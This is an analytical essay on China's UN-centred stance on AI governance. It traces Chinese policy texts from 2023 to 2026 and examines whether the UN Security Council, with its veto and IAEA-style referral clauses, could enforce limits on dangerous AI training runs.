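# China's UN-Centred Approach to AI Governance and Security Council Enforcement

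## How the Security Council enforces rules and what a referral clause does

China's government wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing artificial intelligence (AI). It set out this position in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from October 2023, and developed it in a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. In July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China launched in Shanghai. China is also one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, alongside France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council has fifteen members and is the only UN body that can impose binding sanctions. Any permanent member can veto sanctions by voting against them.

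If states agree on binding limits for dangerous AI and one of them breaks those limits, China's insistence on the UN might help the Security Council enforce them. It might instead place enforcement in the one body where China can shield itself and its partners. China may also have a different aim that has little to do with enforcement.

### What the Charter allows

In Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the organisation, member states give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, cannot make binding decisions on matters of peace. It can discuss a threat and recommend a response, but Article 11 requires it to refer any question that calls for action to the Council.

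The Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. Before using them, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting some or all trade, transport and communications, or breaking off diplomatic relations. If it considers those measures inadequate, or they have already failed, it can use force by air, sea or land under Article 42. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs but makes an exception for Chapter VII enforcement, so a government could not legally defeat a sanctions resolution by arguing that its data centres are a domestic matter.

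Article 39 does not mention broken treaties, so breaching an AI agreement would not in itself give the Council grounds for sanctions. If a state was two months late in declaring a shipment of chips, for example, the Council would have no obvious grounds to sanction it, because the delay would hardly threaten the peace. But the Council could lawfully sanction a state that had never signed the agreement if it judged that what the state was building did threaten the peace.

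The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice a threat is whatever enough Council members are willing to call one. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021), who has sketched an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that an AI emergency could be grave enough to justify Council action. That seems legally right, since Article 39 does not limit threats to armies and weapons, but it is unclear whether enough members would vote to act.

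Once the Council has voted for sanctions, each member state has to put them into effect at home and report back to the UN, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements and their lessons for AI. A ban on selling chips to an offender is therefore only as effective as the customs services of the countries that make and trade chips.

### Nine votes and no permanent member against

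Under Article 27, procedural decisions need the votes of any nine of the Council's fifteen members. The Council treats putting an item on its agenda as procedural, so China could not keep an AI crisis off the agenda if nine members wanted to discuss it. All other decisions, such as sanctions, need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a draft, although those words, read literally, would require all five to vote yes. The United Nations' official record of how its organs have applied the Charter lists cases in which permanent members abstained by choice. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted the practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. A draft therefore needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member against. A government can abstain to let a measure pass without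 endorsing it.

Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, even if it is a permanent member. This duty covers only decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. In those decisions the Council investigates, urges talks and recommends terms, but does not punish anyone. *In Hindsight* (Security Council Report, 2014) explained that the duty does not affect the veto over Chapter VII decisions. A permanent member accused of breaking an AI rule might therefore have to abstain from a vote recommending mediation, but could still veto sanctions.

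Council members have almost stopped honouring even this narrow duty. According to Security Council Report, the last to do so was Argentina, in June 1960, over Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann. In 2014 Russia vetoed a Chapter VI draft on Ukraine without any discussion of the rule. In an article announced by International Law Reporter (2025), the lawyer Akira Kato has since argued for reviving the duty, though this would not change how the Council votes on sanctions.

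### From an inspector's report to the Council

A referral clause is a treaty provision under which an agency reports a state's noncompliance to the Security Council. The best-known example is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Writers on AI governance often cite the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, cites a survey of institutional models in which the agency is one of the most common examples for enforcing rules.

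Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the agency and passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds noncompliance, it must call on the state to remedy it immediately, and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can take these last steps one after another or all at once. It decides by a simple majority of members present and voting, and no member has a veto. China can therefore lose a vote at the IAEA on a case that it could later block at the Security Council.

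On paper this is close to automatic, because the Statute uses "shall" at each step, but practice is looser. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, reviewed the eight cases the agency had handled since 1991 and concluded that the Board may or may not report a state even when noncompliance is clear. IAEA members have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance, and the safeguards agreements, which set the terms of inspection for each country, leave the Board more discretion than the Statute does. Governors represent governments and are slow to report another government, in part because the case would then go to a Council where any of five states can veto action.

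The Board can also find a state in noncompliance and report it to the Council later. When it found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, it put off deciding the timing and content of its report, according to the UK government's statement to the meeting (2025). Article III.B.4 provides a second legal route, requiring the agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence. The Arms Control Association reads the Board's 2005 resolution on Iran as drawing on both provisions.

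The Security Council does not have to act on the report, because the Statute binds only the IAEA and its members, and nothing in the Charter obliges the Council to respond. The Council may impose measures, ask for more inspections, issue a statement or take no action. Findlay recounts that it took no action when the Board reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only". When the Board reported Iran again in September 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) described the move as largely symbolic, since China and Russia could veto any sanctions.

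A referral clause adds little in strict law, because Article 35 of the Charter already lets any UN member bring a dangerous situation to the Council, but it can strengthen a case's evidence and political weight. Other governments can dismiss a rival's accusation more easily than a finding from an agency with inspectors on the ground, and a permanent member that wants to protect the accused has to do so despite that finding, usually in public. The IAEA's Board can also impose penalties itself by suspending nuclear assistance and asking for equipment back, but this hurts only a state that relies on the assistance.

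### The same procedure for AI

One published proposal applies the procedure to AI and names the Security Council. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a complete treaty with commentary. MIRI is an American group that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and would place runs above 10^22 under monitoring. A Coalition Technical Body would do the inspectors' work, tracking AI chips and checking their use. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would oversee it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents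 the draft as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later.

If a party to this treaty, Country X, appears to be training a model with 10^25 operations, ten times the limit, another government can notify X, the Director-General and the Executive Council of its concern. X then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining government can ask for a challenge inspection, and X must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for one. If the Executive Council then determines that X broke the rules, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments are to try milder approaches first. Article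 XII lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and, last, "Appeal to the UN Security Council for action".

The MIRI draft's referral clause is weaker than the nuclear one. The IAEA Board must report the noncompliance it finds, while the MIRI draft only includes an appeal to the Security Council in an open list of steps a government might try before acting alone. The commentary adds that the Executive Council may also escalate its recommendations to the UN, as the executive body of the Chemical Weapons Convention can, but this too is optional.

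Under the draft, the United States or China could also block enforcement before a case reached the Security Council. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and those two countries are its only members, so either could prevent an inspection of its own sites. On the IAEA Board, by contrast, neither can block a decision alone.

Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter as a basis for pre-emptive action without the Security Council, so their scheme does not depend on it. That argument would meet resistance, because Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack, however dangerous the result might be.

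Other proposals involve the Council less directly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* would send serious violations to "a multilateral enforcement body", modelled on the IAEA's reports to the UN, but does not specify which body. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for an agency to gather evidence, support common testing standards and help governments build regulatory capacity, but they gave it no power to refer anyone.

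### Thirteen votes in favour

Suppose the case of Country X reaches the Council. A draft resolution declares the training run a threat to the peace under Article 39 and, under Article 41, forbids every state to sell X advanced chips. Thirteen members vote in favour, including France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. That leaves China and one of the ten elected members, which serve two-year terms.

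| China | Elected member | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstains | 13 | 0 | 2 | Passes |
| Votes against | Abstains | 13 | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| Abstains | Votes against | 13 | 1 | 1 | Passes |

If China abstains, the draft passes because it has thirteen votes, four more than it needs, and no permanent member opposes it. Every UN member must then stop selling chips to X, including China, even though it abstained. If China votes against the draft, it fails despite the same thirteen votes in favour. The last row has the same totals as the failed vote, but the draft passes because the "no" comes from an elected member, which has no veto.

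The veto can also keep existing sanctions in place. If the resolution has no expiry date, lifting the chip ban takes a new decision, which any permanent member can block. China would therefore have reason to bargain over the ban's length and scope before agreeing to abstain. The Council has once written a way around the veto, the "snapback" procedure for Iran, under which old sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

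If X were China or the United States, its veto would defeat the draft even if the other fourteen members voted in favour.

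## What China's AI governance documents say about the UN and about compliance

States have not yet agreed on limits like the one Country X broke, so China has never had to vote on such a case. The best available guide to its position is the seven texts on AI governance or global governance in general that it issued, sponsored or hosted between October 2023 and July 2026. These texts are fairly clear about the role China wants for the UN. They are less clear about which UN organ it has in mind and how far sovereignty should limit outside involvement, and they contain almost nothing about what should happen to a state that breaks the rules.

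### An institution, then a development programme

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) mentioned the UN only once in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, in the last sentence, where it supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on establishing an international institution to govern AI. This is the boldest institutional idea in any of the seven texts but also one of the vaguest, because the ministry did not specify which UN organ should host the discussions or what powers the institution should have. The institution could be anything from an agency with inspectors to a research centre. The initiative does not include the phrase "main channel", which came later.

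President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative at a Belt and Road summit in October 2023. China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations (2023) then sent it to the Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, under agenda items ranging from sustainable development to the convention on biological weapons.

Sovereignty has a narrow meaning in the Initiative. Suppliers of AI products and services to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and laws, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs. These rules protect a country from AI supplied or used by outsiders, but they do not settle whether it may refuse inspectors.

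The Initiative contains nothing about states that break the rules. The ministry wanted developers to build AI that others can review, monitor and trace, which an inspector would need, but it gave no agency the job of checking. The only coercion mentioned in the text is "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which China opposes. This is presumably a reference to American export controls on chips.

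The ministry also called for "consensus-based decision-making". It probably meant how states should write rules, and the phrase leaves open whether an AI agency would need consensus to find a member in noncompliance. If it did, the accused member could block the finding, which no state can do alone on the IAEA's Board.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which China had proposed. Capacity-building here means helping poorer countries acquire the computing power, skills and data needed to use AI. The resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which is much narrower than a central role in governing AI. It covers only civilian AI. It does not use the word "sovereignty", though the Assembly repeatedly asked for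 respect for developing countries' own needs and priorities.

The resolution is not binding, and the cooperation frameworks it recommends are voluntary. This partly reflects the forum rather than China's own position. The General Assembly adopted the text by consensus, with American support and more than 140 sponsors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, and a text with penalties would hardly have passed that way. On the day of adoption, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused the United States of misconduct. He called a proposed US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI and chips "sanctions" and argued that such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment the resolution called for.

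China followed the resolution in September 2024 with its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025) reprints in full. The plan goes a little further than the resolution. It again gives the UN the central role in development cooperation, but it also supports a global system of AI risk assessment, standards and governance "under the framework of the U.N." and proposes joint risk assessments of AI research. Sovereign equality is among its principles. China itself promises joint laboratories, training programmes, ten workshops by the end of 2025, and exchanges on how governments test and certify AI. The plan has no procedure for responding if a joint risk assessment finds a dangerous project.

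Foreign minister Wang Yi (2024) launched the plan in New York with a speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*. Wang wanted an AI governance mechanism within the UN "in which all countries participate". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted that he also attended a high-level Security Council meeting that day, but his AI speech did not mention the Council.

### Points 8, 10, 11 and 12 of the action plan

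The phrase "main channel" appears in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Shanghai AI conference published and China's foreign ministry posted in full. The plan covers safety in more detail than the other six texts, and four of its thirteen points concern rules and who would apply them.

In Point 8, on technical standards, China calls for more dialogue among national standards bodies and supports the work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Only the ITU is a UN agency. Companies generally follow such standards by choice unless a government writes them into law, so a state that ignored one would not break an international obligation. Standards could still be useful to a later treaty, because inspectors could not enforce a limit of 10^24 operations, for instance,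 unless everyone counted operations in the same way.

Point 10, on safety, comes closest to describing an enforcement system. China proposes timely risk assessments, a system for testing and evaluating AI, stricter treatment of riskier systems, information-sharing about threats, emergency response, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. An agency that monitored dangerous AI would want nearly all of this. But China does not specify who would do the testing, whether a government could refuse it, or who would be told of a bad result. In the case of Country X, other governments might share warnings about the training run and prepare for an accident, but none would have the right to enter X's data centre, and no board would decide whether X had broken a rule.

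Point 12 is again about capacity-building and includes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition means that one country accepts the results of tests carried out in another, so companies don't have to repeat them in every market. This could make national testing more uniform, and before trusting a foreign laboratory, governments would presumably want some evidence that it was competent. But it is very different from nuclear inspection, where outsiders check a government's declarations because other states are unwilling to take them on trust.

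In point 11 China takes the UN "as the main channel" and aims to help developing countries close the digital divide. It wants a multilateral system of digital governance that complies with international law and respects "national sovereignty and developmental differences". Since 2023 China has broadened its requirement to respect sovereignty, which now covers the governance system itself as well as those who sell AI abroad. China also backs two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and says their purpose is "meaningful discussions".

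*AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* treats the 2024 and 2025 plans as the beginnings of a centralised, state-led order, with the UN as its administrative voice and China at its core. That may be a fair account of Beijing's ambitions, but it overstates what the plans provide for. An administrative centre needs a way to make others comply, and the two bodies that China names in point 11 have none.

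### What the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue can do

UN members had promised the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, a month after China's action plan, by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Security Council has no part in either body.

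The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They synthesise existing research and can consult outside experts, but they have no power to demand a company's records or visit a laboratory. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes the Panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

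The Panel's first report, prepared for July 2026, kept within those limits. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, the Panel aimed to record where scientists agree and disagree, and left policy to others. Mila, the Quebec AI institute, reported that the Panel's co-chairs called the report a common baseline for governments everywhere.

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. Governments, companies and researchers hear the Panel's report and hold thematic discussions, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a non-binding summary. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China's representative, Jia Guide,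 again called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Xinhua reported in *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) that Jia also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without having to take sides.

If Country X started its forbidden training run, the Panel could explain in its next report why runs of that size are dangerous, and might cite published evidence about X. Delegates could raise the run at the Dialogue, perhaps months later. If the run were part of a military programme, neither body could address it, because the Assembly limited both to the non-military domain.

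Their work could still reach the Security Council indirectly, because a government that brought X's case there could use a Panel report as evidence. The Assembly may also reconsider the mandates of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. Member states could use that review to ask for stronger mandates, though an inspectorate would almost certainly need a treaty. Before the review, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

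On 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the two bodies should help states to agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" and to work towards a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). China's ambassador repeated the "main channel" formula in the same debate, as Xinhua reported in *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China and Guterres support the same two bodies, but China's published plans do not include the verification and oversight that he hopes to build on them.

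### Where the Security Council does appear

The Security Council first appears in China's documents in September 2025, in a text that is only partly about AI. The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), sets out Xi's proposals for reforming international institutions and lists three failings of the present system. The second is an erosion of authority, and the ministry's examples are states challenging Security Council resolutions and imposing unilateral sanctions in violation of international law. China is plainly defending the Council, and the natural reading is that states should obey its resolutions and leave sanctions to it.

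The concept paper lists AI under a different failing, the system's lack of effectiveness, as one of several fields with gaps in their governance. The ministry wanted new rules in these fields to rest on "extensive consensus" and apply to all countries equally, but did not suggest that the Security Council should enforce them. It also made sovereign equality the "foremost premise" of global governance, and included in it a state's right to run its domestic affairs without outside interference. The paper omits the Charter's exception to non-interference for Chapter VII enforcement, though China promises throughout to uphold the Charter's purposes and principles.

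Deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu (2025) applied the general principles to AI at the launch of the Global Dialogue later that month, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. He took sovereign equality to mean that every country has a right to develop AI and to share in decisions about it. He took the rule of law, the principle where enforcement would most naturally fit, to mean resisting the "overstretching" of national security and the use of AI for hegemony. Ma mentioned the Security Council once, as a body on which China has a permanent seat, and then described China as a provider of public goods.

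The longest of the seven texts is the white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, which China's State Council Information Office (2026) released on 17 June 2026. The State Council is China's cabinet and is unrelated to the UN Security Council. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) called the 45-page paper a balancing act between global ambition and financial restraint. The white paper mentions the Security Council seven times. Four mentions are in a passage on peacekeeping and China's duties as a permanent member, where Beijing supports the Council's "primary role in international peace and security". One concerns a ceasefire in Gaza, and one is in a call for more seats for developing countries, especially in Africa.

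In the remaining mention, China accuses "a certain major power", evidently the United States, of blocking Council resolutions, and lists this among the actions that have damaged the UN's authority. Beijing would have some trouble reconciling that complaint with its own conduct if it vetoed a resolution on Country X. The white paper also attributes today's conflicts to poor implementation of the Charter and calls for rigorous enforcement of the international rule of law. Read on their own, these passages could suggest that China wants a more forceful Council.

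In the white paper's main passage on AI, however, China supports a "central role" for the UN but mentions only one UN organ, the General Assembly, in connection with the capacity-building resolution. It wants weapons to stay under human control and hopes to prevent an AI arms race, but proposes no way to verify either. In a complaint about trade and technology wars, it condemns unilateral sanctions as illegal, but it does not discuss when UN sanctions would be justified.

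A month later the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai ended with a chair's statement of fifteen points. Point 11 supports a central UN role and "their due roles" for the Panel and the Dialogue. Point 7 calls for laws, technical monitoring and risk warnings, and point 8 calls on leading AI companies to put guardrails on their models. The statement mentions sovereignty only among the principles of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, whose signing ceremony it records.

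Point 10 would set up crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" for the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. This sounds closer to the Council's work than anything in the earlier AI texts, but it would not cover Country X. Governments, including China's, usually find it easier to agree on measures against such non-state groups than against another state.

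### Five words

The table shows how many times five terms central to an IAEA-style system appear in the English versions of the seven texts, counting singular and plural together.

| Text | Security Council | Verification | Inspection | Sanction | Noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
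| Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Global Governance Initiative, September 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White paper, June 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chair's statement, July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both uses of "sanction" are complaints about unilateral sanctions. The Chinese version of the action plan has no equivalents of the five terms either, so the translators did not leave them out. "Compliance" appears in the action plan, but it concerns open-source software and the lawful use of data.

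It is debatable how much this silence proves. Governments rarely put penalties into a statement of principles, and it would be odd to design inspections before agreeing on what to inspect. The table doesn't show that China would reject verification in a negotiation. It is more telling that the wording hardly changed in almost three years, while China added much more detail on standards, training, data and energy. Beijing was also willing to write about American coercion.

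### Three meanings of "UN-centred"

"UN-centred" can mean universal membership, in which every state has a seat and an equal say. It can also mean General Assembly process, in which states work through non-binding resolutions and the bodies they create. Or it can mean Council authority, in which the Security Council rules on dangerous uses of AI and enforces its decisions. Only Council authority would stop the sale of chips to Country X under UN law.

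Universal membership has the strongest support, which appears in all seven texts. Examples include Wang's mechanism for all countries and Ma's warning that AI governance must not become the preserve of rich nations. Support for working through the General Assembly has been nearly as strong, at least since 2024. China sponsored an Assembly resolution, backed the Panel and the Dialogue before they existed, and has endorsed them since.

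China treats the UN as the main channel for AI governance, but not the only one. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether a new China-US AI Dialogue marked a change of position, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also talk to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

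None of the seven documents directly supports Security Council authority over AI. That support has to be inferred by combining the white paper's general backing for the Council's role in peace and security with its separate warning that misuse of AI creates new security risks. The inference is reasonable, but China does not draw it in these documents. It also fits poorly with the concept paper's principle that global affairs "should be decided by all", since the Council does not work that way. China's remedy in the white paper is to give developing countries more seats, and the paper does not mention the veto.

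A Chinese diplomat could therefore quote the white paper whether instructed to let the chip ban on X pass or to block it. The passages on the Council's primary role and on rigorous enforcement of international law would support letting it pass, while those on sovereignty and on countries that stretch national security to hold back others' technology would support blocking it.

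## The case that China's stance could support Council enforcement

On the most hopeful reading of China's documents, the diplomat with instructions on Country X would let the chip ban pass. This reading assumes that China regards the Security Council as the only legitimate source of sanctions, accepts that the Council can address AI, and has joined weapons treaties that allow violators to be referred to the Council. If China had signed a UN agreement on AI with a similar clause, it would have no objection in principle to the Council enforcing it.

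### Sanctions only from the Council

Chinese officials object when governments bypass the Council, whether with armed force or with sanctions. Han (2026), in *Address by Chinese Vice President Han Zheng at general debate*, urged states to oppose unilateral military actions that "circumvent Security Council authorization". In a declaration on international law signed in June 2016, the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers described unilateral sanctions with no basis in international law as an example of some states imposing their will on others. They also warned that governments adding their own sanctions to the Council's can defeat the purpose of the Council's measures. On this view, every state must apply Council sanctions and no state should go beyond them.

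The Charter supports this doctrine more strongly for force than for sanctions. Article 2(4) forbids states from using force against each other, and the main exceptions are self-defence and Council authorisation. No article forbids a state from stopping chip sales to another, and Western governments generally regard their own sanctions as lawful. China applies the doctrine mainly to other countries' sanctions, since it has penalised American arms companies under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 without Council authorisation. It defends those penalties as a response to what others did first.

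China's stance still gives Beijing a reason to want a Council that works. If China vetoed the chip ban on X, the United States and its allies, which control much of the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, could cut X off anyway. China would then face the kind of sanctions it calls illegal, and Washington might penalise Chinese companies that kept trading with X. By abstaining instead, China could have bargained for a say over the length and scope of the sanctions.

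A veto would also make it harder for Beijing to argue that other governments should leave sanctions to the Council. If those governments stopped expecting the Council to act on AI, they would deal with dangerous projects outside it, and China's permanent seat would give it less influence. Some might consider bombing X's data centre, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow as a last resort. China opposes the use of force without Council authorisation, so it has some interest in sanctions that might make such force unnecessary.

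The strength of these reasons depends partly on who can supply X. If Chinese companies could sell X enough good chips, a ban by other countries would do less damage, and a Chinese veto would protect a customer and a partner. The logic also has a gap, because a government can hold that only the Council may impose sanctions and still vote against every sanctions resolution.

### What China has told the Council

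Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become a "runaway horse" and backed a central coordinating role for the UN in setting guiding principles, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Guterres went further at the same meeting and supported calls for a new UN body, possibly modelled on the IAEA.

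In October 2024 Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, told a Council briefing on scientific developments that new technology brought challenges to international peace (Fu, 2024, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). That month the Council issued a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members. Switzerland recalled at the next AI meeting that the Council had resolved in this statement to take more systematic account of scientific advances that could affect peace and security (Digital Watch, 2024, *9821st meeting*). China therefore agreed that the Council should follow such advances, though this falls far short of agreeing that the Council should regulate them.

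At that next meeting, in December 2024, Fu proposed risk assessments, testing systems, different rules for different categories of AI, and new laws, but he addressed them to "the international community" and did not propose that the Council apply them. In *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*, the journalist Zhang (2024) highlighted Fu's insistence in the same speech that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI.

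The sentence that best supports the view that China's stance could allow Council enforcement comes from deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu's speech on 24 September 2025, at a high-level Security Council debate chaired by South Korea's president. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) reports him as saying that the Council has the primary responsibility for peace and security and is "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance".

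A year later, on 23 September 2026, France held what the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) called the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed it. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, including on risks that arise within AI systems themselves. Fu also wanted broad consensus soon on a global governance framework, as an institutional safeguard for international peace and security. This linked AI rules to the Council's area of responsibility more directly than China had done before, but in Xinhua's account Fu gave the Council no role in upholding the framework.

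In the technology debate of 24 November 2026, Fu warned that AI and unmanned systems could escalate conflicts, Xinhua reported. This supports the hopeful reading, because a technology that can escalate wars could plausibly produce a threat to the peace under Article 39. But Fu also defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes, and opposed using a technological lead to interfere in other states' affairs. X's government could use both points by describing its training run as civilian research and the chip ban as an attempt by richer countries to keep their lead.

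Ma's speech does not mention binding measures such as sanctions, compulsory inspections or action under Chapter VII, and neither do the reported parts of the other statements. The closest is Ma's call for "accountability mechanisms", which in context concerns ethical norms and the responsibilities of those who develop and use AI.

### How much "duty-bound to assist" covers

The word "assist" does not deserve much weight, because the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence and international peace*, an automatic English transcript, has a different version of the sentence. In it, Ma calls the Council's role in "advancing" AI governance "indispensable". "Assist" suggests that another body leads and the Council helps, while "advancing" could mean a larger role. In both versions China gives the Council a real part in governing AI, but neither makes clear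 what the Council may do.

The rest of the speech is a better guide. Ma supported the Council in exploring how peacekeepers could use AI. Ma also wanted it to give "due regard" to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals, and to promote a joint international response. The Council could meet both of these modest requests with briefings and statements. In the sentence about the Council's duty, Ma also spoke of managing "non-traditional security risks", a term Chinese officials use for dangers such as terrorism, epidemics and cyberattacks, as distinct from war between states. The term might cover a powerful AI system that escaped human control, though it is a poorer fit for a government that deliberately exceeded a training limit.

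The threat of terrorism could give the Council a way to make binding rules on AI. Acting under Chapter VII after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which requires every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' funds. In 2004 it used the same method in resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. China voted for both resolutions. A similar resolution on AI could oblige every state to guard its most dangerous models against theft and to screen buyers of large amounts of computing power.

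The Council has begun to consider AI in its counter-terrorism work. On 11 September 2026 it held a briefing in which speakers were expected to concentrate on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Members also planned to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Talks over its language on new technology and other matters were reportedly tense, even though the statement would impose no sanctions.

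Even a binding resolution of this kind would let Country X go on training its model, as long as X kept it away from terrorists. If X left the model unprotected, other governments would have a legal argument against X, and the Council would have shown that it can legislate on AI. China's requests since 2025 fit this sort of enforcement fairly well, but they don't extend to enforcement against a government for what it builds itself.

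### Members who would rather discuss AI elsewhere

China's acceptance of a Council role looks more significant when compared with Russia's refusal. At the 2023 meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all and preferred expert talks in specialised forums. In December 2024, Russia told members that the Council was not the appropriate format for discussing AI as a separate subject. In the 2025 debate, it said it had difficulty seeing how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate. It also objected that the Council has only fifteen members, too many of them Western, and that the Western members might impose rules that preserve their technological lead.

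Russia's position had not changed by September 2026. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reported that deputy ambassador Alexander Repkin wanted a UN cybersecurity forum to deal with AI-assisted attacks and a group of government experts in Geneva to deal with autonomous weapons. The experts had adopted a consensus report that month with a working definition of such weapons, and Repkin argued that the Council should not undermine their work. Neither forum would have an obvious reason to take up X's training run unless it was tied to a weapon or a cyberattack.

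Russia supports a coordinating role for the UN as a whole, but in 2025 it asked other members not to confuse this with its view of the Council. A government can therefore be UN-centred on AI and still want the Council to stay out of it. China shares some of Russia's complaints, about small groups of countries making the rules and about developing countries' weak representation, but it has not concluded that the Council should stay out. This is probably the best evidence that China accepts AI as Council business. Russia's position is still a practical difficulty, because Russia could veto a chip ban even if China did not.

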